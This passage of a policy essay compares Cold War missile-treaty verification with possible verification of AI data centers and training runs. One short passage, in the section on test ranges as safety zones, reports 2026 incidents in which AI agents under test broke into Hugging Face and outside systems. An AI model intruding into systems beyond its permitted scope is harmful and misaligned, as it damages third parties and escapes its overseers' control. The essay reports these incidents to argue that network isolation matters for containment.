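| Team names the site and the type of inspection | 4 to 48 hours after its scheduled arrival |
| Owner stops missiles and large containers from leaving the site | Within 1 hour of the naming |
| Owner brings the team to the site | Within 9 hours of the naming |
| Briefing at the site | Up to 1 hour |
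| Inspection | Up to 24 hours, or longer if the team needs it to finish |

The owner knew most of a day ahead that inspectors were coming, but not where they would go. Once the inspectors named the depot, the owner had an hour to move anything out legally. Sending a truck out after that would break the treaty, and satellites had up to eight hours to see it before the inspectors arrived.

At the briefing, an escort told the team how many missiles were present and marked their positions on a copy of the diagram. Up to ten inspectors then checked this information. They could guard the exits, stop any vehicle until they had searched it, and read the identifiers. They could also look into buildings and containers large enough to hold a missile, meaning that each dimension was at least 97 percent of the missile's. They could not take photographs, but if something remained unclear, an escort would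 photograph it twice and each side would keep one print.

### Deadlines for reporting changes

An accurate entry would soon have been out of date without further reports. The U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on Notifications Relating to the Treaty* contains dozens of deadlines, including these:

| Event | When the owner had to report it |
|---|---|
| Change in the listed data | Within 5 days, unless another rule applied |
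| Transfer of a spare missile between facilities | Within 48 hours of arrival |
| Start of digging for a new silo | Within 5 days |
| New facility | At least 30 days before it came into use |
| New missile factory | At least 90 days before the first missile left |
| Planned changes in deployed forces that year | By February 1 |
| Complete new set of data | Within 30 days of the end of each six-month period |

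Suppose the depot sends three missiles to a repair plant. The trip may take up to 30 days. Within 48 hours after the trip ends, Russia reports the dates, the means of transport, both facilities and the three identifiers. The depot's total falls by three and the plant's rises by three. If inspectors later find one of those identifiers at the depot, either the report was false or the missile has returned without notice. Identifiers also make it harder to show inspectors the same missile at two sites, and inspectors could not detect either kind of cheating from a total alone.

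After the baseline period, each side could make 15 data update inspections a year, with at most two at any one facility. If a country had 60 facilities open to inspection and the other side chose 15 different ones at random each year, a false entry at one of them would face a 25 percent chance of inspection in the first year. Over three years the chance would be

1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58.

This assumes that inspectors always notice the problem when they visit the right facility. In practice, they would also use satellite images and other intelligence to choose sites, which should improve their odds of finding it.

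If Russia opened a second depot, it would give 30 days' notice and then report the opening within five days. It would send the diagram within 48 hours of that report. The United States would have 60 days from the report to make a new facility inspection, which worked much like a baseline inspection. It could not make any other kind of inspection there until it had made this one or the 60 days had passed.

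### Keeping facilities 100 km apart

Article IV of the treaty also limited where the depot could be. Storage sites, factories and repair plants for a type of ICBM had to be at least 100 km from that type's deployment areas, silo bases and rail-mobile bases, from test ranges that launched it, and from places that built, repaired or stored its mobile launchers.

A truck can cover 100 km in a few hours, so the rule would not have delayed a determined government for long. It was more useful for interpreting satellite images. Apart from the few spares allowed at each base's maintenance facility, any spare missile 50 km from launchers that could fire it had to be in transit.

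The rule mostly applied by type, since a launcher for one type of missile could not fire another without conversion. A depot could therefore be close to a base for a different type, but new storage sites for silo-based missiles had to be at least 100 km from every silo base. If an existing depot for intermediate-range missiles was less than 100 km from a silo base, its owner could still convert it to store ICBMs, but only types not assigned to that base.

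### Closing a facility

Russia could close the depot by removing the missiles and their support equipment. It could move the missiles to another listed facility or destroy them. To destroy missiles made for mobile launchers, it had to give 30 days' notice and burn or blow up the stages while American inspectors watched. It also had to crush, cut up or blow up parts such as the nozzles and motor cases.

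The rules for other items depended on what satellites could see. A silo had to be dug out to a depth of at least eight meters or blown up to a depth of at least six. The hole then had to stay open for 90 days so that satellites could photograph it. The treaty provided no inspection for silos, but inspectors were needed when a mobile launcher was eliminated. The launcher's owner had to destroy the mechanism that raised the missile and cut at least 0.78 meters off the chassis, but could then use the vehicle for other work. According to the legal analysis, the treaty forbade reattaching the pieces because the Soviet Union had welded sections back onto some SS-23 vehicles after eliminating them under the INF Treaty.

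An ordinary warehouse at the depot could remain standing. Russia would report the closure within five days, and the United States would have 60 days to conduct a close-out inspection to confirm that the missiles and equipment were gone.

A closed depot would still have been a convenient place to hide missiles because it had the right buildings and roads. Article V, paragraph 27, therefore prohibited any activity connected with strategic arms at a closed facility unless the owner declared the facility again as a new one. The ban did not cover weapons in transit. Each side could make three short-notice inspections a year at formerly declared facilities. This quota stayed the same as more facilities closed, so each one became less likely to be inspected.

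### The narrow scope of suspect-site inspections

START I also allowed "suspect-site inspections" to look for secret assembly of mobile ICBMs or their first stages. Inspectors could go only to facilities on an agreed list, not to any place that looked suspicious. A plant had to go on the list if it had no permanent monitors at its gates and began making missiles at least as large as a mobile ICBM, or if such monitoring ended there. Each suspect-site inspection counted toward the annual limit of 15 data update inspections.

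If an American satellite had photographed an unfamiliar warehouse with missile-sized doors, the United States could have raised it in the joint commission but could not have sent inspectors on demand. START I's inspections therefore provided strong evidence about declared sites, but each side relied mainly on its own intelligence for undeclared ones.

### New START's data exchange and its collapse

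New START kept this system in a simpler form. It took effect on February 5, 2011, and both sides met its limits by February 5, 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). The first data exchange was due within 45 days of the treaty taking effect, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and the parties then exchanged full data twice a year. Identifiers now covered all ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers. A U.S. Department of Defense reporting form has fields for the type of item, its location and identifier, the change in number, the new total and the date.

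Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Up to ten could be at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could check the number of warheads on a missile they chose. The other eight covered undeployed weapons, converted or eliminated items, and closed facilities.

Both countries used these rights almost fully. They made 328 inspections before pausing in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, close to the 324 that two countries would make in nine years at 18 a year each. By February 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, or nearly six a day.

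The system then failed in stages. From March 2020 each side still received the other's reports but could not check them on site. In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspections resume, arguing that Western sanctions and visa rules kept its inspectors from traveling. On February 21, 2023, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty but would stay within its numerical limits. Russia stopped sending data and most notifications. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, and by June it had responded by withholding most of its own reports. Both countries continued to notify each other of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

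When New START expired on February 5, 2026, its lists were about three years out of date. The two countries have not agreed on a replacement. A future treaty would need a new baseline because neither side can now trace individual missiles from their last verified entries.

### An entry for a data center

A declaration for an AI data center could follow the same pattern. MIRI's draft agreement would require one for any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. For a big campus, an entry might look like this:

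| Item | What the owner would declare | How inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Coordinates, boundary and a floor plan of each hall | Satellite images and a walk through the site |
| Operator | Owner, operator and main tenants | Company records and interviews |
| Chips | Types and numbers in each hall, serial numbers, and spares | A count of racks, with a sample opened |
| Power | Grid connection, generators and usual load of each hall | Electricity meters |
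| Network links | Number and capacity of cables between halls and leaving the site | Inspection of cable entry points |

Each declared item would help to check the others. For example, 40,000 H100s draw at most about 28 megawatts, excluding other equipment and cooling, so a steady load of 80 megawatts at a hall declared to hold that many would need explaining. But a power figure cannot replace a count by chip type, because newer chips do much more computation per megawatt.

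The floor plan would have the same legal importance as a START I site diagram. Without it, an owner could show inspectors three halls and describe a fourth as offices. The list of network links would help inspectors tell whether the campus could train a model jointly with another campus.

### Counting chips and watching them

Inspectors could check a declaration without opening every server. Suppose an owner declares 100,000 chips in racks of 72, or about 1,390 racks. Inspectors could walk through all the halls, count the racks and compare them with the floor plan. They could then open a random sample of racks to check the number and type of chips.

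If the owner had put undeclared newer chips in 5 percent of the racks, inspectors would need to open about 60 racks at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that held them. If the share were only 1 percent, they would need to open about 270 for the same chance. Large-scale cheating would therefore be fairly easy to find. But 1 percent of this campus is 1,000 chips, over 60 times the size of the largest undeclared cluster that MIRI's draft allows.

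Serial numbers would help show that the owner had not moved the same chips from one inspected site to the next. A printed label is easy to copy, but some AI chips, including the H100, also contain a secret key that their maker can vouch for. An inspector's computer can send the chip a random number, and the chip returns a signature that only its own key could produce. The owner could cheat by passing the number over the network to a chip elsewhere. To prevent this, inspectors could unplug the server's outside connections and attach their computer directly.

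Counting chips mainly requires access, trained people and time. It would not have to wait for new security features, as monitoring the chips from another country would. However, a count would not show what the chips had been calculating.

A count is also valid only for the day inspectors make it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, leaves cameras and tamper-evident seals at nuclear sites between visits. Inspectors could similarly put cameras at a data center's loading docks and hall doors, and seals on its racks. A broken seal would require an explanation and perhaps a new count.

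Data centers would strain this system because technicians often have to open racks. If 5 percent of 100,000 chips failed each year, the owner would replace about 14 a day. If each replacement were reported separately, one campus would send more than twice as many reports a year as the United States and Russia exchanged under New START. Because chips are much smaller than missiles, a rule that let inspectors search any container large enough to hold a chip would cover almost every box in the building. It would be more practical to search only at the exits and to keep spares in a sealed room. Cameras might also reveal commercial or military secrets, so the two sides would have to agree on what the cameras could film.

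### When an owner would have to report

Owners could record the replacement of a failed chip with an identical one in a monthly log, and keep the failed chips until inspectors had counted them. Other changes would need quicker reports. An owner could announce a new hall 30 days before its first chips arrived, and report each delivery within 48 hours with the serial numbers, as START I required for missile transfers. Owners would also need to give notice before replacing old chips with a more powerful type or adding cables between campuses.

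START I's 60-day period for inspecting a new facility would be far too long for data centers, since a hall full of chips could finish a forbidden training run before inspectors arrived. Inspectors should therefore count the chips and install their equipment before the owner switches the hall on. Owners would then need a guarantee that inspectors would come promptly, since expensive chips lose value while they sit idle.

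Retired chips would need rules like those for mobile launchers. An owner could destroy them in front of inspectors or send them to another declared site, whose entry would then list them. Unrecorded sales would let a buyer assemble a secret cluster. Inspectors would also need to check closed data halls later, because their power lines and cooling would make them easy to restart.

### Disclosure under domestic law

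Governments have already asked for some of this information. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports on large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. Its initial threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data center. At 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100, that is

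10²⁰ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵) = 50,000 chips,

or about 3,000 times MIRI's limit for undeclared clusters. The order did not ask for chip types or serial numbers, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025.

European Union rules adopted in 2024 cover much smaller sites, because their purpose is to track energy use. Data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power must report each year. Five hundred kilowatts is enough for about 700 H100s, without allowing for other equipment. The reports include the location, owner, operator, floor area, energy use and network traffic, but not the number or type of AI chips. The rules also exempt data centers that serve only defense and civil protection, which are among those a rival government would most want to see.

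## Agreed test ranges and declared training sites

A list of facilities shows where a country keeps its weapons. The missile treaties also restricted where a country could test new ones, and an AI treaty could similarly restrict where developers train new models.

### Why treaties regulated tests

No government wants to rely on a missile that has never flown. Some failures appear only in flight, when the stages separate or the warhead heats up on its way down, so engineers can't find them all by firing a motor on a stand or running a computer simulation. Repeated flights also show how reliable the missile is. If all of its first *n* flights succeed, the 95 percent lower confidence limit on its true success rate is the *n*th root of 0.05, which is 55 percent after five flights and 89 percent after 25. SALT II allowed for a test program of about 25 flights. Each country could develop one new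 type of light ICBM, and had to settle its size and weight, to within 5 percent, by the 25th launch or the last launch before deployment, whichever came first.

Flight tests are also hard to hide. Infrared satellites can detect a rising missile's exhaust, and radars can track its warheads as they come down. The Soviet Union aimed test missiles at the Kamchatka Peninsula, on its Pacific coast. In 1973 the United States began building a large radar on Shemya Island, at the western end of the Aleutians, partly to monitor Soviet compliance. The Soviet Union suggested in 1975 that this was an illegal ABM radar. American officials believed they had settled the matter by discussing it, according to the State Department's compliance report in the record of a 1979 U.S. Senate hearing.

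SALT II used flight tests to decide which launchers counted as holding missiles with MIRVs. START I also used them to count warheads. A new type of missile counted as carrying at least the largest number of warheads it had carried on any test flight. If a missile went through the procedure for releasing a warhead but released nothing, that also counted as a warhead. Otherwise a country could have rehearsed a ten-warhead attack with a missile that carried only one.

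### The ABM Treaty's ranges

Article IV of the ABM Treaty exempted missile defenses under test, but only within "current or additionally agreed test ranges," and it capped each country at 15 launchers across all its ranges. The exemption let the two countries test new interceptors outside their defended areas. Without the cap, a range could have become another defended area.

The treaty did not name the ranges. In April 1972 the American delegation listed its own as White Sands, New Mexico, and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, and the Soviet one as Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. The Soviet delegation replied without saying whether this list was right. In a statement that FAS reproduces, it said that both sides understood what a test range was and that each could identify the other's current ranges by its own national means.

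This caused trouble in October 1975, when the Soviet Union installed a new radar on Kamchatka, in the area where its test ICBMs landed. The United States identified it as an ABM radar. Kamchatka was not on the American list, so the Soviet Union might have been setting up a new ABM range without the agreement that Article IV required. But an older ABM radar already stood there, so Kamchatka might have counted as a current range in 1972.

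The State Department did not consider the new radar strategically significant, but raised the issue to correct the record. The Soviet Union answered that a range with radars had existed on Kamchatka when it signed the treaty. It later acknowledged that Kamchatka and Sary Shagan were its only ABM ranges, and the two countries clarified how either could establish another.

Some American critics took the radar more seriously. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* described it as the start of long Soviet experience with battle-management radars, which take longer to build than any other part of a missile defense. An official at the 1979 hearing also said that the Soviet Union was developing defenses it could deploy faster than those at Moscow, in case either side abandoned the treaty. However, Article IV limited where each country tested and with how many launchers, but not how much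 it learned, so both could legally gain such experience at an agreed range as long as the equipment was fixed in place.

An agreed list of test ranges in 1972 would have prevented the dispute over Kamchatka. SALT II included such a list for ICBMs. It named American ranges near Santa Maria, California, and at Cape Canaveral, Florida, and Soviet ranges around Tyura-Tam and Plesetsk. Either country needed only to notify the other to add an ICBM range.

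In 1974 the Soviet Union reported that it had dismantled the ABM test launchers that exceeded the cap, following agreed procedures. American intelligence indicated that the Soviets had not fully followed the procedures for several launchers. These launchers no longer mattered militarily, but the United States objected because it wanted later reports to be accurate.

### Separating two uses of one range

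Test ranges also contained ordinary air defenses. In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw signs that a radar from the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system, was tracking ballistic missiles descending toward an ABM range. The ABM Treaty banned testing air-defense equipment for use against ballistic missiles, but both sides accepted the use of air-defense radars to help measure tests and keep a range safe. The Soviet Union denied testing any air-defense radar for missile defense. The tracking stopped soon after the United States complained.

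The two countries later adopted a rule that did not depend on a radar's purpose. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985), neither would launch a ballistic missile toward an ABM range, or an interceptor from it, while air-defense equipment there was operating. If an unidentified aircraft appeared during a launch, the country could switch the equipment on but had to explain why within 30 days. Observers therefore only had to establish whether a radar had been on during a launch.

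In *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (1978), the American commissioner recorded a related limit on phased-array radars used to measure tests. Those with a potential above three million, the treaty's dividing line for large radars, could be located only at ABM test ranges.

### Test launchers and telemetry

ICBM ranges needed similar limits, because a launcher that can fire a test missile can usually fire an armed one. SALT II exempted test launchers from its main limits, but neither country could increase the number of these launchers by 15 percent or more, or convert them into deployed launchers. The Soviet Union already had weapons at one range, Tyura-Tam, where it had 18 launchers for missiles designed to send a warhead part of the way around the Earth in orbit. SALT II required it to dismantle 12 of them and let it convert the other six for testing.

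START I replaced the percentage with fixed numbers. According to the treaty text from the U.S. State Department, each country could have up to 35 ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles at its test ranges for the first seven years, and up to 25 after that. The limit on test launchers fell from 45 to 40 at the same time. Even if all 25 missiles had carried ten warheads each, they would have added only 250 to the 4,900 that the treaty allowed on deployed missiles.

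Ranges also had to be at least 100 km from silo bases, missile-train bases and the deployment areas of road-mobile missiles, so that a launcher at a base could not be passed off as test equipment from a nearby range. Test launchers had to stay at ranges, except for short trips by rail. An owner could bring a deployed mobile launcher to a range for a test and either count it as one of its 20 mobile test launchers or keep counting it as deployed. A launcher still counted as deployed could stay for at most 45 days, and no more than three such road-mobile launchers and three such rail-mobile launchers could be at a range at once. These details mattered because an exemption for testing can provide cover for a banned weapon, as the United States later alleged had happened under the INF Treaty.

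SALT II expressly mentioned launches from deployment areas, so not every test had to start at a range. START I required notice of every flight test of an ICBM or submarine-launched missile, wherever it began, and Russian Life (2009) notes that the requirement covered rockets carrying objects into space.

The other side could also record a missile's telemetry, the measurements it radioed to its engineers in flight. SALT II let each country encrypt these signals unless doing so impeded verification of the treaty. The two sides could easily disagree about which data were needed for verification.

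START I largely removed that argument. The testing country chose what to measure, but had to broadcast all of it and then hand over the tapes and the data needed to interpret them. It could not encrypt the signals, send them in a narrow beam, jam reception or store the data in a capsule for later recovery. As an exception, the treaty allowed encryption or encapsulation on up to 11 flights a year. No more than four of these could be of any one type of missile that had flown with a device for releasing warheads. A flight that used both methods counted as two.

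### Listed sites for frontier training

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues contains several parts of a similar system for AI. Before a training run of more than 10²² operations, a state would report the run's code, data and expected size. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, whereas START I gave neither country a veto over the other's flight tests. Monitors could also request checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

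*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a less restrictive case, in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let a joint body monitor it. Developers could still build more capable models, but neither country would take the other by surprise. Companies would keep records in which any later change is detectable. The joint body would compare these records with lists of chips and request access if they did not match.

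Daley's case does not restrict where a declared run takes place. With that restriction added, it would resemble the test-range rules closely:

| Rule for missile tests | Counterpart for AI training |
|---|---|
| Agreed ranges for missile-defense tests | Large training runs only at listed sites |
| Cap on missiles and launchers at ranges | Cap on H100-equivalents at listed sites |
| Notice of each flight | Notice of each run and its planned size |
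| Open telemetry and tapes | Records during the run, and checkpoints |
| 100 km between ranges and bases | Separate buildings for training and for serving customers |

The cap would determine how much warning a rival received. Suppose that developers must use listed sites for runs above 10²⁶ operations. At half its rated speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 20,000 H100-equivalents would need

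10²⁶ ÷ (20,000 × 10¹⁵) = 5 million seconds,

or 58 days. Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, would need about 25 hours. A cap of 20,000 would give inspectors time to act, but it is less than 2 percent of what that one site already has. An agreement meant only to provide warning would probably need a much higher cap, with monitors in place before each run began.

Monitors would also have to know that a listed site had no extra chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking data centers for hidden rooms by adapting the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of inspecting nuclear plants against their designs.

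### How far training resembles a flight test

Training is even more necessary for a new model than flight tests are for a missile. A country can build an untested missile and hope that it works, but an untrained model can do nothing useful. A limit on training therefore applies before a dangerous model exists.

A country can still get around the rule by copying someone else's model or by using a more efficient method that keeps its run below the threshold. Daley also points out that giving a finished model more computing time to reason can add capabilities without any new training. A missile program needs many flights, each giving observers another chance to see it, but one successful training run can supply any number of copies.

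Training also gives a much weaker external signal. Chips in a large run often work in step, so their power use rises and falls together in a pattern that a meter at the grid connection might detect. But the owner could smooth the pattern by using batteries or giving idle chips useless work. Daley describes a similar problem in the 1963 nuclear test ban negotiations, when seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. A training treaty could not make the same compromise, because all large training runs happen inside buildings.

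Listing training sites is much less useful than listing missile test ranges, because a missile launch is recognizable wherever it happens, while a training run at an unlisted site could look like ordinary computing. To be confident that only listed sites were training large models, inspectors would have to monitor every other large data center.

Training records are a better match for telemetry. Developers already log how a model's errors fall during training, and they save checkpoints so that a hardware failure does not ruin the run. A treaty could require them to share this data, as START I required for missile telemetry that was already being collected. Training records would be harder to check, because they come from the owner's machines, whereas a rival could compare telemetry with its own radar track of the missile. Inspectors could test the records by repeating a short, randomly chosen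 stretch of training between two checkpoints and seeing whether the results nearly matched. They would also have to compare the declared run with the computing capacity of the whole site. If the chips could have performed 10²⁶ operations in the period and the declared run used 6 × 10²⁵, the owner would need to account for the remaining 4 × 10²⁵.

Monitors would have to receive the records while training was under way. Daley writes that if they discover a forbidden run only after someone has copied the finished model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

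### Training at sites that serve customers

Training AI models and serving them to customers use much the same hardware, so a site can do both at once. At Colossus 2, 5 percent of the chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks while the other 95 percent served customers.

A cloud company might notice such a run by its size, since large training jobs occupy thousands of chips for many days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers this method unlikely to work between states. A government that controls a whole data center can split one large job into many that look innocent.

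The same paper discusses building the network so that a site can run models but not easily train them. An operator can spread the many layers of a large model over several groups of chips. When the model answers a question, nearly all the data moves forward from the early layers to the later ones. In training, error signals also have to travel back, so equipment that allowed only forward traffic between groups would obstruct it. This equipment would probably need a custom design, and it is unclear how easily an owner could defeat it. Limiting the speed of the links inside each server would help less, because running and training models both benefit from fast links.

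START I used a comparable physical difference to separate satellite launches from weapons tests. Countries could use ICBMs to launch satellites from up to five space launch facilities, but could not flight-test missiles there with reentry vehicles, the casings that protect warheads on the way down. Launching a satellite doesn't require a reentry vehicle. Fast links between servers are harder to give up because many data centers use them for lawful work.

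Inspectors might instead measure what the chips are doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, during training, serving and work unrelated to AI. Some recordings included training hidden within declared serving, the most important case for a treaty. But an H200 in a test rig is far easier to measure than a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips, where the owner could also adjust the work to look like serving.

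The 1985 rule on radars suggests separating serving and training by time. An owner could switch a hall from serving to training only after giving notice, disconnecting customers and admitting monitors. This would let companies use the same expensive chips for both, but monitors would still need instruments in the hall while it was serving customers.

### Where a training run begins and ends

A missile test has a clear start and finish. The start and finish of AI training used to be almost as clear, because developers did most of it in one long run on a fixed collection of text. They now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

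Generating the attempts is the same kind of computing as serving customers. As a rule of thumb, generating a token, or short piece of text, takes about two operations for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Learning from that token takes about six. If a developer generates ten attempts of equal length for every one it learns from, it uses about 20 operations per parameter on generation for every six on learning. A treaty that counted only the learning would leave out more than three-quarters of the computation. The developer could also generate the attempts at ordinary data centers and send them to the listed site, where the cap would apply to only a small part of the work.

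START I dealt with a similar evasion by counting simulated warhead releases as real ones. An AI treaty could likewise count every attempt made for training, whether or not the developer used it. This rule would be hard to enforce when the attempts came from customers' conversations, which a company might record for ordinary reasons and decide to use months later.

Developers also keep training models they have already released. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations for each run, a company could train one model in ten stages of 9 × 10²⁵ operations and reach nine times the threshold without declaring anything. The treaty would have to add up all the training behind a model, including the training of any earlier model it was built from. Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning and later adjustments in their definition of a training run, and set a separate ceiling of 10²³ operations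 for further training of models that predate the agreement. The lower ceiling is necessary because many of those models are already public.

### Test ranges as safety zones

Missile ranges also protect people. A missile that fails over empty desert or ocean is unlikely to hit anyone, and range crews can destroy one that veers off course. Supporters of remote data centers might hope for similar protection from an AI system that behaves dangerously before its developer releases it.

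Two sets of incidents in 2026 show why distance would not provide it. In July, according to the evaluator METR, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet.

The models reached their targets over networks, so a remote location would not have stopped them. Containment depends on what a site's computers can connect to and whether someone can cut those connections quickly. Listed training sites could be more strictly isolated than ordinary data centers, because they would not need to serve the public. But a rule that covered only training would not have applied to these incidents, which happened during tests. The treaty would also have to specify where developers could run their most dangerous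 tests. Inspectors would have to check the isolation themselves, since Anthropic's error shows that an operator can be wrong about it.

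## The 9M729 missile and the end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty ended in 2019 after a dispute over missile tests at a declared Russian range. The United States accused Russia of using an exemption for naval and air-launched missiles to develop a banned ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied it. While the treaty was in force, neither government published enough evidence for outsiders to settle the question.

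### Testing naval missiles on land

A cruise missile flies on wings through the atmosphere. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km but allowed missiles with the same range on ships and aircraft. Engineers may prefer to test a naval missile from land. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* cites a Russian press report of a 2,600 km flight in 2013. In the press report, a Defense Ministry source said that launching the naval missile from land saved money and made it easier to collect data.

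Article VII allowed such tests. The text reproduced by the Arms Control Association exempts a cruise missile that is "not a missile to be used in a ground-based mode" if the country launches it at a test site from a fixed land-based launcher used only for testing. The launcher must also be distinguishable from launchers for ground-launched cruise missiles.

Satellites could check the conditions on the launcher fairly well, since a fixed test stand looks different from a missile truck, but they could not check the condition on the missile, which was about how its owner planned to use it. The ABM Treaty's exemption for space-tracking radars had the same weakness.

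Another paragraph of Article VII had a much tighter exemption for research rockets. Each country could fly them over otherwise banned distances, but only from fixed, above-ground launchers at listed sites, with no more than 35 launchers in all. It had to announce each launch at least ten days ahead. These conditions did not apply to naval cruise missiles, so a country could fly one 2,000 km without telling anyone, and foreign analysts had to work out for themselves what it was.

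The treaty also measured range differently for ballistic and cruise missiles. A new ballistic missile's range was the longest distance it had flown in a test. Russia's RS-26 flew about 5,800 km in 2012, which seems to have put it outside the treaty as an ICBM, although its next two tests covered only about 2,050 km, according to the Congressional Research Service. A cruise missile's range was the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, so a country could not make a long-range cruise missile legal by testing it only on short flights.

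### The American account

For years the United States said little in public about the violation it alleged. In November 2018, Daniel Coats, then the Director of National Intelligence, gave what *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (The Diplomat, 2018) called the most detailed American description of it.

As Coats explained in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia had probably begun developing the 9M729 in secret by the mid-2000s and had finished a full program of test flights by 2015. It first flew the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, and then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Either kind of flight could be legal by itself:

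| Launcher | Distance flown | Legal if |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, for tests only | Well over 500 km | Russia meant the missile for ships or aircraft |
| Mobile | Under 500 km | The missile could not fly as far as 500 km |

The INF Treaty allowed a cruise missile to be tested at ranges above 500 kilometers from a fixed test launcher on land if it was not meant for ground-based use, and it allowed missiles with ranges below 500 kilometers to be launched from trucks. The same missile could not qualify under both rules. If Russia flew the 9M729 more than 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher and a shorter distance from a truck, then the missile had a banned range and Russia could launch it from a truck.

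The American case therefore depended on showing that the same missile had made both kinds of flight. This was difficult because Novator, the bureau that designed the 9M729, was developing similar cruise missiles at the time. Russia also tested legal cruise missiles from the same site, and Coats thought it had probably counted on them to hide the violation.

This difficulty helps explain why the United States took six years to make a public accusation. Rose Gottemoeller, then an under secretary of state, told Congress in 2015 that officials had known about the tests since 2008. At first they had no reason to rule out a new naval or air-launched missile, and they learned only later in the series that it was ground-launched. Two senators had asked whether the Obama administration kept quiet to protect New START, which the Senate approved in 2010. No public evidence rules that out, but tests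 arranged in this way would have delayed an accusation anyway.

### The Russian account

On November 29, 2017, Christopher Ford, the New START critic who was by then on the National Security Council staff, publicly identified the missile as the 9M729, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said it could not reach the banned range.

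Lieutenant General Mikhail Matveyevsky, who commanded Russia's missile and artillery forces, gave the 9M729's range as 480 km in TASS's *Russia's new missile does not violate INF Treaty*. He described it as a version of the older 9M728 with a more powerful warhead and better guidance, and said the extra weight had cut its range by 10 km. He also said the factory loaded just enough fuel for the permitted range and troops could not add more.

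Outsiders could not check how much fuel the factory loaded. Russia also cited a September 2017 exercise in which it said the missile flew its maximum range, less than 480 km, but a flight shows only that a missile can fly at least that far.

Matveyevsky spoke at a display for foreign military attachés and journalists near Moscow on January 23, 2019. Russia showed them the missile's container and a new launcher that carried four missiles, twice as many as the older one, according to TASS's *Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729 for Iskander-M launchers*. American and NATO officials stayed away and called it a public relations event. The Americans added that seeing a container could not establish how far a missile flew.

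Podvig (2019), in *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile*, thought the briefing had clarified several points. Russia presented a diagram in which the two missiles had nearly identical fuel tanks and engines, and attributed the 9M729's extra 0.53 meters to its warhead and guidance. Matveyevsky said that, apart from ICBMs, every surface-to-surface missile launched from the Kapustin Yar test range between 2008 and 2014 had stayed under the treaty's range limit. Podvig urged the United States to say outright whether this was false.

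Matveyevsky's statement may not have covered naval missiles, which Russia left out of the table of launches it showed. If Russia recorded the long flights from the fixed launcher as naval tests, his statement could have been literally true even if the American account was correct.

### Russia's complaints about American weapons

Russia, in turn, accused the United States of violating the treaty in three ways. The most serious charge concerned the Mk-41, a launcher that fires both Tomahawk cruise missiles and missile-defense interceptors from American ships. The United States had put Mk-41s on land at a missile-defense site in Romania, which became operational in 2016, and planned to do the same in Poland.

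The United States replied that the land-based launchers could not fire Tomahawks without changes, including new software. Ryan (2017) judged in *After the INF Treaty* that the United States had an unintended and untested ability to launch banned missiles, and had come so close to a violation that the difference might be negligible. The treaty's text favored the American side, because it counted a type of launcher only after one had contained, launched or been tested with a ground-launched missile. But Russia could reasonably worry without showing that this had happened, because it could not inspect the software.

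The second complaint was about target missiles for testing American defenses. One of these, the Hera, used motors from retired Minuteman II ICBMs and flew about 1,000 km. The United States called it a research booster, and the treaty allowed research rockets under the conditions described above.

Russia's third complaint was that armed drones counted as cruise missiles. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that used aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and applied its limits to those that delivered weapons from the ground. A large armed drone fits this definition well. Unlike a missile, it normally returns to base, but the definition does not mention returning. The Pentagon's own reviews found that all three programs complied with the treaty.

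### From first concern to withdrawal

The main steps took 11 years, according to the Congressional Research Service:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Russia begins the tests that later raise American concerns |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration tells Congress |
| May 2013 | American officials raise the issue with Russia |
| January 2014 | The United States briefs its NATO allies |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly finds Russia in violation |
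| December 2016 | Russia reportedly deploys the missile |
| October 20, 2018 | President Trump announces that the United States will withdraw |
| December 4, 2018 | NATO foreign ministers endorse the American finding |
| February 2, 2019 | The United States gives six months' notice, and both countries suspend the treaty |
| August 2, 2019 | The treaty ends |

Liang (2025) reports in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* that by 2019 the United States had told its allies that Russia had four battalions of the 9M729. Ryan cites a report that each battalion had four launchers. At four missiles per launcher, the force could have had 64 missiles ready to fire, plus any spares.

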